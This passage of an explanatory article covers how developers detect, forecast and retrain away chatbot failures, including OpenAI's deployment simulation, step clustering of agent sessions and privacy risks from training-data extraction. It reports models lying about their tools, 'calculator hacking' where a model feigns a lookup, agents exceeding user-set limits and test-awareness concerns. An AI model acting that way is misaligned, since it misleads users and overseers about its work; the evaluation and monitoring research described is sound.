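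False alarms can also make a successful fix look less effective than it was. In the invented date example, the grader made no mistakes, so it counted 240 errors in 200,000 chats before retraining and 30 afterwards. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 440 chats before and 230 after, and a fix that removed seven in eight errors would appear to have removed about half. If a first filter kept only the 300 chats that ask for a date calculation, false alarms would almost disappear, because only 60 good answers would be left for the grader to misjudge.

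A developer can estimate a steady false-alarm rate and subtract it, but a new model may write in a different style that triggers the grader more often. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.10% to 0.14%, flags would go from 135 to 175 per 100,000 with no increase in real failures.

People can check for false alarms by reading the flagged chats, provided the users have agreed to it. Reading 135 chats takes a day. Missed failures are much harder to find. If the grader misses ten failures per 100,000 chats, someone would have to read about 10,000 unflagged chats to find one. Developers can plant known failures to estimate the miss rate, but planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

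Grading every conversation is also expensive, since running 20 separate graders over 700,000 chats would take 14 million calls to a reasoning model. OpenAI has described a method called LASER, which uses cheap statistical classifiers to help choose which conversations a reasoning model should evaluate. This saves money, but a failure unlike anything the classifiers have learned might never reach the reasoning model.

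### How rare is too rare

A cluster must reach a minimum size before people may see it, and 50 chats is a reasonable example. A failure that occurs three times per 100,000 chats produces 50 cases in about 1.7 million chats on average, and the developer would need about 2.1 million to be 95% sure of reaching 50. Both figures assume that every case lands in the same cluster. In the date example, a quarter of the cases landed elsewhere, which would raise the average requirement to about 2.2 million.

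A known failure is easier to measure because a grader doesn't need a minimum number of similar cases. OpenAI does not expect its own method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Finding a failure that nobody has described takes more evidence. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect any new type of failure that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. Under those conditions, a failure has to occur about 20 times in the sample on average, or 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations. The calculation is sound, but they could not confirm that the audit detects every type of failure that appears at least ten times.

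Log mining will mostly miss much rarer failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of containing it. A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a single case is unlikely to form a cluster or convince anyone that the fault is real. Yet if ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users each had one chat, the failure would occur about 50 times a week.

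Ranking failures by count is also a poor guide to harm. Graders flagged invented facts in GPT-5.4's responses at a rate of 322 per 100,000 and extremist content at 4.6. Invented facts would therefore reach a minimum cluster size about 70 times sooner than extremist content, regardless of which does more harm.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are more likely, then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose one chat in 1,000 concerns drug doses, and a dangerous failure occurs in one in 10,000 of those, or one in 10 million of all chats. A sample of 100,000 chats about doses would contain about ten cases, and dividing the measured rate by 1,000 would give the rate across all chats. The developer would need a classifier to pick those chats out of 100 million, and would first have to suspect that drug doses were a problem. For that reason OpenAI still regards staged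 attacks and targeted tests as necessary.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Developers usually count failures after release, when users have already encountered them. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues published a way to count them before release by testing the new model on old logs. OpenAI piloted the method for the GPT-5.4 system card and used it again for GPT-5.5.

The method begins with a random sample of users' messages from the current model's logs. For each one, OpenAI keeps the conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and discards everything later. The candidate model then writes the next response. In the date example, the prefix would end with the question about 15 July, and the candidate model would have to work out the date without seeing the old answer of 15 October.

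An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list of categories, freezes a grader for each category, and counts how often each occurs. These rates are a forecast of how often users will encounter each kind of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the two sets of rates, so anyone with access to the traffic can check the forecast.

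The simulation covers only one response, so it can't show how a conversation would develop after the new model's answer. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in early trials. The prefixes also contain the old model's earlier replies and users' reactions to them.

Simulated conversations give the candidate model few clues that it is in a test. When the researchers asked a separate GPT-5.2 to judge whether a conversation was a test or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly labelled 98.9–100% of conventional tests. The candidate model therefore has less opportunity to behave well only because it recognises a test.

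The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models, GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI left out some kinds of traffic, including business accounts. Of the 20 categories, eleven concerned content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and nine mostly concerned dishonesty and shortcuts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI publicly registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before release, and again on 20 April, after improving the simulation. The team had not yet looked at the real results, but the final forecasts were not strictly made before release.

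### How good the forecasts were

Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the categories differ so much in size. Invented facts were about 70 times as common as extremist content, and any sensible forecast would predict a large gap. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the published rates, compared with about 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2.

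Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with that no-change assumption, scoring each forecast by the probability it gave to the real count. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66, so a result at least this favourable would be quite likely even if the method had no advantage). For GPT-5.4 overall, OpenAI would have done about as well by using the old rates as its forecast.

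The average includes both accurate forecasts and large misses. GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the observed rate was 207, so it predicted a threefold rise that the no-change assumption would have missed. For invented facts, it forecast a fall from 268 to 127, but the rate rose to 322.

OpenAI argues that the method should be judged on categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, because those matter most for a release decision. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of 11 such cases, compared with 3 of 9 where rates were steadier. This fairly describes where the method helps, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

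The researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine content categories. Over three releases there were 13 large changes in those categories. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and the existing tests did for 7.

Three of the 13 cases involve extremism, where the tests recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a direction. The simulation was scored correct on all three, but the predicted rates were very small. For GPT-5.4, its forecast rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, or about one extra response in a sample of 200,000. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 and the tests on 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

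A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often forecasts of large changes are right. In the same nine categories, the simulation forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 on 12 occasions, and the real rate changed by that much in 7 of them. It got the direction wrong twice. Before GPT-5.2, for instance, it forecast that help with violent crime would fall by more than half, but the observed rate rose by about a quarter. Developers therefore have good reason to investigate an alarming forecast and to be somewhat suspicious of a reassuring one.

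The comparison of exact rates with the existing tests also needs care, because the team corrected a mistake after seeing the results. The mistake had made the existing tests look worse than they were. After the correction, the simulation led in 6 of 9 categories instead of 8, and the researchers no longer present this as confirmation, although p is still just under 0.05. They reported both versions, which makes the rest of their account easier to trust.

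To find the source of the errors, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic and compared the results with its real behaviour. The model and the users' messages were the same in both, so any gap had to come from the simulated environment. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI sees this as good news because it can fix its software more easily than it can predict how users will change.

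### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for the failure that OpenAI also uses as its best example of the method working. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had looked something up. Users could not easily tell, so they would rarely have complained or given a thumbs-down, and training on their reactions would have had few examples of the failure to learn from. The failure would not have appeared in a summary of what the user asked for either.

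Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release using GPT-5's conversations, their automated audit detected it. Simulation had an advantage over clustering the old model's failures, because the old logs only needed to contain the ordinary requests that provoked the behaviour in the new model, not the behaviour itself.

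The team already knew about calculator hacking when it ran this test, and the behaviour was common. OpenAI names it as the misaligned behaviour with the highest rate in its forecasts. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence that the audit is sensitive. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new type of failure, which is consistent with no new type occurring above the detection limit but is weak evidence about rarer ones.

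The rate had fallen to 11 per 100,000 by GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A developer relying on the forecast would have concluded that the problem was almost gone when it had roughly tripled. This category considerably worsened the method's overall score. Without it, the simulation and the no-change assumption would have scored almost the same.

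The paper's appendix lists these figures without explaining them. The main text attributes the miss mainly to the simulated environment. The researchers suspect that they generated responses with different software from what serves users, and they have since changed their setup. That fits a fault involving a browser tool, because a small difference in how the tool behaves or how the model receives it could stop the model from misusing it. But this is still a suspicion, and the paper reports no new forecast of calculator hacking with the corrected software. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.1 started doing this.

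### Failures inside agent sessions

Tool calls are harder to handle in agent sessions, where one task can involve hundreds of them. A candidate model can't safely repeat those calls on live systems because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools for about 120,000 sessions in which its staff used Codex, its coding agent. This model had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

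A separate model, the judge, then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart. OpenAI tuned both the imitator and the judge over eight rounds, and both ran on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might identify the real session more often.

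Clustering whole agent sessions can hide failures, because a session may contain 200 sensible steps and one bad one, and a short summary will probably leave the bad one out. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system from the security company Rival that clusters individual steps instead. It embeds each message, tool call or tool result separately and groups them with k-means, and a language model names each group from a small sample. Because the language model doesn't have to process every step, the method needs little compute even for millions of them. The system can also sort steps by matching text patterns, which works well for error messages because they tend to repeat the same words.

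Dar lists five problems that Rival's staff found this way, and labels the account anecdotal. In one, a cluster of failed searches led staff to a tool that reported "no matches" for valid search patterns. Agents usually worked around it and often finished their tasks, so records of success or failure would not have revealed it. In another cluster, agents investigated things outside the limits the user had set. The other three problems were a fact about the infrastructure that agents looked up again on every run, a program missing from their environment, and an expired authentication token.

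These examples make it plausible that step clusters reveal faults that don't show up in task results. They don't show how often this happens, because Dar doesn't report how many clusters led to nothing useful or how many faults staff found by other means. Retraining would be the wrong fix for most of the faults in these examples. The broken search tool, the missing program and the expired token need ordinary repairs, while overstepping the user's limits is the clearest candidate for new training data.

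In a second exercise from the same paper, which is easier to check, four AI agents judged which of the same 2,737 warnings from a code security scanner were real. All four were wrong about 574 of them, compared with about 120 if their errors had been unrelated. Nearly half of the shared errors came from one code repository where the answer key may be wrong, so training on that cluster might have taught the agents to repeat the key's mistakes. Even without that repository, the agents shared 309 errors, against about 65 expected by chance.

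The results also depended on how steps were grouped. Dar's text patterns grouped steps by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. When he applied k-means to embeddings within each tool, the same steps split by subject, such as database queries or web forms. The subject groups still helped locate failures, since all four agents were right only about a quarter of the time on flaws in web pages and on network security, but the groups didn't describe the mistakes.

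To group the mistakes themselves, Taxi used a small decision model, which returns a probability instead of text, to score 11,760 steps for errors. It then built 28 categories from the 594 highest-scoring steps. In one family of errors, agents drew a conclusion from a failed or empty search. Taxi found 5.6 of these errors per 1,000 steps for DeepSeek R1 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are minimums because Taxi sorted only about 5% of the steps it scored, and Dar describes this part of the system as experimental.

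### Searching for failures without waiting for users

A developer can also write questions until the model fails, which avoids both the privacy problem and the wait for rare cases to turn up. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates this by building a tree of test questions, in which each new question grows out of an earlier one. Sometimes the system chooses a subject far from those it has tried, and sometimes it makes a small change to a question the model got wrong, to see how far the weakness extends.

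To decide which question to build on next, it adds a bonus for neglected questions to each one's failure rate:

score = E/N + β√(ln N_parent / N)

Here N is the number of times the system has built on a question, E is the number of those attempts that made the model fail, and N_parent is N for the question one level up. The constant β sets how much weight the score gives to exploration. Suppose one question has led to 6 failures in 10 attempts and another to 1 in 2, with 12 attempts in total and β at 0.5. Their scores are about 0.85 and 1.06, so the system tries the second question next, despite its lower failure rate.

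ProbeLLM only uses questions with checkable answers, and the model that writes them can search the web and run code to verify the answers. When the tested model fails, another model describes the error, and the system embeds that description together with the question, so failures can group by what went wrong as well as by subject. It clusters them with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and, unlike k-means, leaves isolated points out. To describe a cluster, a model compares failures at its edge with the most similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. For the date fault, that comparison could show that the chatbot fails on "90 days" but succeeds on "three months".

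On the four models the paper compares, ProbeLLM produced 10 to 19 failure clusters, whereas fixed benchmarks produced 2 to 6. But ProbeLLM's clusters are much smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B, the benchmarks gave 4 clusters averaging about 60 failures and ProbeLLM gave 19 averaging about 13, a total of roughly 240 failures in each case. Some of the extra clusters may therefore be subdivisions of the same weakness. When Huang and colleagues clustered both sets of failures together, few of the resulting groups contained cases from both, which partly answers this objection.

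Between 32% and 51% of the failures, depending on the model, fitted no cluster and remained isolated cases. Two earlier methods did worse, leaving 61% and 77% unclustered on the one model that allows a comparison.

A high failure rate in this kind of search doesn't mean that users often see the failure. Llama 3.1 8B got 86% of the questions wrong when the search started from a general-knowledge test, but the system was searching for questions the model would get wrong, and real users might never ask them. Because the search is restricted to checkable answers, it also misses much of what chatbots get wrong, including flattery, bad advice and calculator hacking, where a model may do the arithmetic correctly but describe it falsely. A developer could fill part of this gap by turning each cluster into a grader and running it on logs to see which weaknesses users actually encounter.

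### Open-ended clusters or fixed categories

Most developers would want to use clusters to find failures and fixed categories to count them. Deciding how to divide resources between the two is harder, because fixed categories miss failures that their writers didn't anticipate, and clustering can't find anything left out of its summaries.

OpenAI's audit is a compromise in which a model examines responses without a list of failures, and the failures it finds are then added to the list. Its one success so far was retrospective. Clio's published findings mostly concern people who break the rules and the classifiers that monitor them, and Taxi's are anecdotal. None of the three includes a measurement of how many failures it missed, so the evidence does not yet show which approach finds more.

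A comparison on the same logs could settle the question. OpenAI, for example, could take a million chats from before it discovered several failures, all from users who allow this use. One team would cluster summaries of the chats, and another would have a model audit each response without categories. Both would have the same budget and know nothing about the later discoveries. The 20 existing graders would also run on the chats, to show how much of what the teams found was already covered.

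Each team would have to reproduce a suspected failure on new prompts before it counted, and outside specialists would rate how much harm it could do. The specialists would also read 5,000 randomly chosen chats in full. A failure that affects one chat in 1,000 should appear about five times in that sample, so reading it would expose common failures that both teams had overlooked. Checking for rarer failures would require planted examples.

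If the clustering team found most of the failures discovered later, and the audit team found few that the clustering team had missed, there would be little reason to have a model examine every response. If the audit found many more, especially failures like calculator hacking that don't show up in a summary of the request, developers should use clusters mainly to organise failures detected by other means.

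## Making training data from a failure without copying users' chats

After confirming a failure, a developer still needs examples that teach the model to do better. In the invented example about dates, the developer has 240 chats with wrong answers and a one-line description of the fault: the chatbot counts forward as if every month had 30 days. The developer can train on the chats as they are, correct the answers and train on the result, or set the chats aside and have a model write new examples from the description.

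The original chats preserve how people ask, including typos, pasted letters and impatient follow-ups. But the model's answers in them are wrong, so they can only be used as negative examples, like the rejected edits that Cursor uses to train Tab. A low reward for "15 October" makes that answer less likely but doesn't teach the model that the right answer is 13 October.

Corrected chats pair a real request with the right answer, so they are probably the closest match to what users will ask next. However, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* that companies often have human annotators write the corrections, which means people read the private requests before training begins. Removing personal details first is unreliable. The creators of a public collection of chats from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models,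 had tried to remove every conversation with identifying details, but Yu and colleagues searched about 12,000 of its requests and still found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text. If a model writes the corrections instead, annotators don't have to read the requests, but the users' words still enter the training set.

Synthetic examples don't have to contain any of the user's words. The developer can produce as many as it wants, including hard negatives that no user has asked. However, the examples contain only what the description mentions and what the generating model fills in, and a model may write neater date questions than people do.

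### What a model can repeat

People can check a cluster title before publishing it, but they can't read a model's weights that way. Training on a chat can therefore leave a private detail in the released model that nobody notices until a stranger's prompt brings it out. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights encode a particular training text so that the model gives it a very high probability, from extraction, where someone gets the text back out. Researchers often test for extraction by giving the model 50 tokens of a training text and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

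How often a private detail appears in the training data strongly affects whether a model reproduces it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained four small models, of one to two billion weights, on 75,000 ordinary examples plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the words that had come before a private detail and checked whether it produced the detail.

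Gemma 2 reproduced 46.9% of the details that appeared five times in its training data and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. For Llama 3.2, the share rose from 16.4% at five appearances to 94.7% at 20. Gemma 3 reproduced almost none of the details that appeared up to ten times, but 61.7% of those that appeared 50 times. In a separate test with the same 50 details at every level, Gemma 2 reproduced none after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

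A detail that appears once in a large training set therefore seems fairly safe from this simple attack, at least in models of this size. But retraining aimed at a failure tends to repeat details. A user who keeps getting wrong answers may paste the same letter five times. The developer may include rare failures several times to increase their effect, or write ten variations on one chat that all contain the same phone number.

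These models are much smaller than commercial chatbots, and earlier research found that larger models memorise more. But one of the training tasks taught the models to pick personal details out of text, which may have made the attack easier.

Noor and colleagues also trained the models with differential privacy, which limits how much each example can change the weights and then adds noise. With a privacy budget of 5, the attack recovered none of the details in 9,600 attempts, but some models became much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%, Llama's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4% and Gemma 2's from 86.5% to 73.8%. A phone number that appears in 50 examples has an effective budget of 250, which gives no meaningful guarantee, so a better attack might still recover it.

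Other measurements of how much training data an attacker can recover range from almost none to almost all, depending on the attacker's access and on what counts as success. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) studies models that can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Helped by the visible words around them, one model filled in 56.22% of the hidden tokens correctly, but it reproduced only 0.37% of the snippets word for word. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that an attacker recovered 94.9% of the users' requests in the training data. That attacker knew how each request began and had tampered with the base model before the developer trained it, so a company that trains its own base model doesn't face this attack.

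Reinforcement learning can also leak training data, even though it rewards answers and doesn't train the model to copy text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave open models only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models wrote a user's request themselves. Some of these requests were copies of training questions, including questions used only in reinforcement learning. That training had made some questions about a million times more likely, though the most extreme cases they report still had a probability of only about one in 100,000.

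Barbero and colleagues also found that comparing texts letter by letter missed at least nine in ten of the near-copies that embeddings picked up. Many of these were maths questions with a few numbers changed. How much a near-copy reveals depends on the secret, since a phone number with two wrong digits reveals little, while a paraphrase of someone's account of their divorce may reveal everything in it. Their method doesn't carry over directly to commercial chatbots, because the company controls the marker.

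Narrow training may leave a clearer trace of its data than broad training does. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes recovering training text by comparing a model's next-word probabilities before and after narrow training, then exaggerating the difference. Retraining on one failure is narrow in this sense. A company can reduce the risk of this kind of recovery by mixing the failure examples with a lot of other data and by not publishing the model's output probabilities.

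### Forge, from failed run to new example

A developer who decides to write new examples can follow Forge, a procedure described in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* by Tianyu Yuan and Zhuzhong Qian of Nanjing University. They designed it mainly to improve the prompts of programs built on language models. Forge treats any run that scores less than full marks as a failure.

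A model, GPT-5.5 in the main experiments, reads the record of the failed run along with the names and descriptions of the existing clusters. It adds the failure to a cluster, creates a new cluster, or rewrites a description that is too narrow. In one run, an agent told to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers missed one because it looked only at the first page of results. Another agent accepted only two of ten payment requests on Venmo for the same reason. Forge put both failures in a cluster called "incomplete paginated search", a name that isn't specific to music or payments. Unlike k-means, this method doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. But it handles failures one at a time, so their order can affect the clusters.

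Forge writes new examples when its prompt revisions stop helping, usually 25 at a time. Clusters with more failures get more of them, so a cluster with 10 of 50 failures would get five. The examples rotate through four types, which the date fault can illustrate:

- A positive example needs the same correction, such as finding the date 60 days after 10 March, which is 9 May.
- A negative example is a hard negative, such as finding the date three months after 15 July.
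- A boundary example changes one condition that decides the answer. If a contract states that every month counts as 30 days, then 15 October is correct.
- A stress example hides the question in a long letter full of other dates.

A second model then checks that the answer is right and that the example fits its cluster and type. Both models can use tools, such as Wikipedia search, so they don't have to rely on memory. Yuan and Qian counted the attempts on four benchmarks, and 234 of 270 produced a usable example. Some of the rejected examples had wrong answers, which would have taught the model new mistakes.

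Forge raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 55.7% to 72.2%. Yuan and Qian tested its parts by adding them one at a time. Revising the prompts alone raised the score to 64.2%. Adding synthetic examples based on randomly chosen training questions lowered it to 62.4%, but basing them on failure clusters raised it to 68.2%, and using the four types raised it to 72.2%. This is good evidence that extra examples help when they target failures and can hurt when they don't. However, Forge changed only the model's prompts, not its weights.

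In a separate test, Yuan and Qian did change the weights. They trained a model by reinforcement learning on three benchmarks, with and without 80 to 93 examples from Forge added to the original 100 or 200. With the added examples, correct answers out of 100 rose from 57 to 65 on questions that need facts from several articles, from 69 to 73 on labelling financial data, and from 43 to 51 on identifying criminal charges. All three scores rose, but each comes from a single run on a small test, so any one gain could be luck. Yuan and Qian also didn't test adding the same number of untargeted examples, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

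Forge takes its failures from benchmark training questions rather than users' logs. Benchmark questions come with correct answers, whereas a developer working from logs needs a grader to find the failures and a reliable way to produce the right answers. Using benchmarks also let Yuan and Qian avoid the privacy problem. Forge gives the model that writes new examples the cluster description and one of the actual failed runs, which would be a user's chat if the failures came from logs.

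Forge's instructions forbid copying the failed example word for word, but neither model checks for private details. One published boundary example keeps the failed question's actor and awards-ceremony clues and changes only which form of his name it asks for. A boundary example based on a chat about an illness could likewise keep the patient's facts. Forge supports writing examples from failures, but it hasn't tested whether the description alone would have been enough.

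### Private text behind added noise

Another approach is to train a model on users' text under differential privacy. Yu and colleagues, at Google and Sun Yat-sen University, trained a model on 180,000 real requests from Chatbot Arena, adding noise during training. They then had the model write a million new requests, and generating these used no more of the privacy budget.

The synthetic requests covered the same subjects as the real ones, but in different proportions. In the second step, the researchers sorted the synthetic requests into 1,000 clusters, counted how many real requests were closest to each cluster, and added noise to the counts. They then kept synthetic requests from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count. If 3% of the real requests were closest to a cluster of Python questions, for example, about 3% of the final set came from that cluster. This step raised the privacy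 budget only from 5.94 to 5.98.

To measure the quality lost, Yu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer every request and trained copies of a seven-billion-weight model on the results. GPT-4 then compared each copy's answers to 800 real requests with those of a baseline model trained on public test questions. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the copy's answer.

| Training requests | Privacy budget | Preferred to the baseline |
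|---|---|---|
| Real requests | No limit | 68.9% |
| Real requests, with noise during training | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Synthetic, before matching proportions | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Synthetic, after matching proportions | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, after matching, stricter budget | 2.91 | 65.6% |

Replacing real requests with matched synthetic ones lowered performance by only about one percentage point. Adding noise while training on the real requests and answers lowered it by about eight, perhaps because the noise then also had to hide the answers, which are much longer than the requests. But a privacy budget of 5.98 is loose, since it allows one request to make a result up to about 395 times more likely.

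The small loss is also an average over ordinary requests, so a rare failure could disappear without affecting it. In 180,000 requests, a fault that affects 35 in every 100,000 would occur about 63 times, and one that affects three in 100,000 would occur about five times. The noise on each cluster's count is typically around 10, which would hide the second fault. Applying the method only to the 240 chats with wrong dates wouldn't help, because spreading them over 1,000 clusters would leave most clusters empty and all of them noisy.

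Yu and colleagues also discarded the chatbot's answers, so their generator learned what people ask but not what went wrong. A developer could find failures by running the released model on the synthetic requests and grading its answers. If date questions kept their real share and wording, a million synthetic requests would produce about 1,200 wrong dates, which the developer could train on without using any user's chat.

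Apple leaves the text on the user's device. In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, it describes the method it adopted in 2025 to improve features such as email summaries:

1. A model writes many messages on different topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, without access to any user's email.
2. Apple turns each message into an embedding and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
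3. Each device compares them with a few recent emails and picks the closest synthetic message.
4. The device reports its choice with noise, so Apple learns which messages are popular overall but not which one any device picked.
5. Apple uses the popular messages to produce training or test data, or writes variations, such as an invitation to play football, for another round.

A made-up example shows how Apple could estimate totals from noisy reports. Suppose 10,000 devices choose among 100 messages, and each device reports its true choice half the time and a random message the other half. A message that matches nobody's email gets about 50 reports. One that is the true choice of 400 devices gets about 250, and Apple could recover the 400 by subtracting the expected 50 and doubling the rest. A message that is the true choice of 10 devices gets about 55, which is too close to 50 to distinguish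 from chance. The privacy budget in this example is about 4.6.

Apple doesn't publish its privacy budget or any measure of how much the method affects quality. For a related feature that generates custom emoji, Apple says hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it. The method matches the subject and style of emails, so it would show that people write about tennis but not that the summaries of those emails are wrong.

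Synthetic data can work when the developer already understands the errors, as with Google's keyboard, Gboard. *Proofread* (2024) describes a Gboard feature that corrects a whole sentence with one tap, which Google trained on artificial versions of common typing errors. In *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) also gave some synthetic examples more weight than others. They chose the weights to predict how models would perform in live A/B tests, with help from a small privacy-preserving language model on users' devices. Real use therefore influenced the weights without supplying the text of the examples. Typing errors are an easy case, though, because a short list of rules can describe most of them.

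Google has also extended its system for analysing encrypted uploads so that it can train on real text that nobody at the company can read. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training programs that run inside the system, add noise and release only the results, such as the trained model. Google uses the system for Gboard and reports faster training, better accuracy and smaller privacy budgets than with its previous method. Training on real text keeps the wording that a cluster description loses, but the noise prevents the model from learning much from something only a few people type.

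### How much detail a description needs

A description of a failure can protect users and still reproduce the failure if the details that identify people are different from the details that cause the fault. In the date case, the two don't overlap at all: "counts forward as if every month had 30 days" reveals nothing about anyone, but it is enough to write questions that the chatbot gets wrong. Anthropic's training on synthetic relationship scenarios is a harder case that also suggests this approach can work, although nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the scenarios.

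The two kinds of detail overlap more when the failure depends on someone's circumstances. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose to people who have both epilepsy and kidney disease. A description has to include both illnesses to reproduce the failure, but in a cluster with few patients, including them might help a neighbour guess who is in it. The developer can still write the example with any adult age and either gender if these don't affect the dose, which removes two of the details that the attacker in *CLIOPATRA* used to find a target.

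Clio-style summaries don't make that distinction well, since they often keep a patient's gender and leave out whether the answer was right. A prompt written for retraining could instead ask for the conditions under which the model fails and exclude facts about the user that don't affect the answer. Nobody has published a test of such a prompt on real chats.

Some failures depend on details that no summary of a chat would contain. OpenAI's simulation badly underestimated calculator hacking even though it started from real conversations, and a written description would have left out even more. The missing details probably concern OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI could add them without exposing users.

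For each failure, the developer can look for the most general description that reproduces it often enough. The developer starts with a broad description, writes 100 questions from it and runs the released model on them. If "gets dates wrong" produces 10 errors and "gets dates wrong when counting days" produces 35, the description needs more detail. If "treats every month as 30 days when counting forward" produces 78, the developer can stop. This confirms that the description reproduces the failure, but training on these tidy questions might still not fix the model's errors on the messier ones that users write.

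A company could test this with 40 confirmed failures from chats that users have allowed it to use for training, including 10 that depend on private facts such as an illness. It would train four copies of the same model, each on the same number of examples. The first copy would get real requests with corrected answers, the second would get examples written from a description and one real chat, as in Forge, and the third would get examples written from the description alone. Each of these three sets would cover all 40 failures. The fourth copy would get synthetic examples unrelated to the failures, to show how much any extra training helps. The company would then compare all four copies on later chats from other users.

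Staff would also plant invented phone numbers and diagnoses in the source chats, some once and some ten times. Outside researchers would try to recover them from the descriptions, the new examples and the trained models.

If the third copy fixed almost as many errors as the first, the company would have little reason to train on users' chats to repair failures like these. If the third copy fell behind only on the 10 failures that involve private facts, the company would know which users to ask for permission. If the second copy kept up with the first but the third did not, the difference would come from the one real chat that the generating model had seen, and the company could use the planted secrets to measure how much privacy is lost by showing the model that chat.

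## How long a fix takes, and whether it lasts

To fix a failure by retraining, developers have to notice it, diagnose it, agree on what the model should do instead, make the training data, and then train, test and release a new model. Companies publish few dates for these stages, and most of the durations they publish cover several stages at once. Some of the shortest are for remedies that involve no retraining.

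### Quick remedies

The simplest fix is to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about 24 hours, but this works only if the previous version didn't have the fault. Otherwise, a developer can add an instruction to the system prompt, send risky chats to a different model, or update a classifier that blocks bad answers. These three fixes don't change the model's weights, so the model still has the fault.

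OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models had picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Staff testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added a prompt instruction to suppress it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who like the creature metaphors, which implies that the model still had the habit.

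A safeguard outside the model can also compensate for a fault that OpenAI knows about at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.806 on a difficult test of disallowed sexual content, a statistically significant drop from the previous Instant model's 0.857. OpenAI released the new model with an extra safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users.

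Quick remedies are not always much quicker than retraining. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), posted on 2 September, included a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. By 28 September, OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). OpenAI released a retrained default model five days later.

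### Noticing and diagnosing

The goblin case also has the clearest published dates for a diagnosis. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look alarming. OpenAI investigated further only after it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and both staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures.

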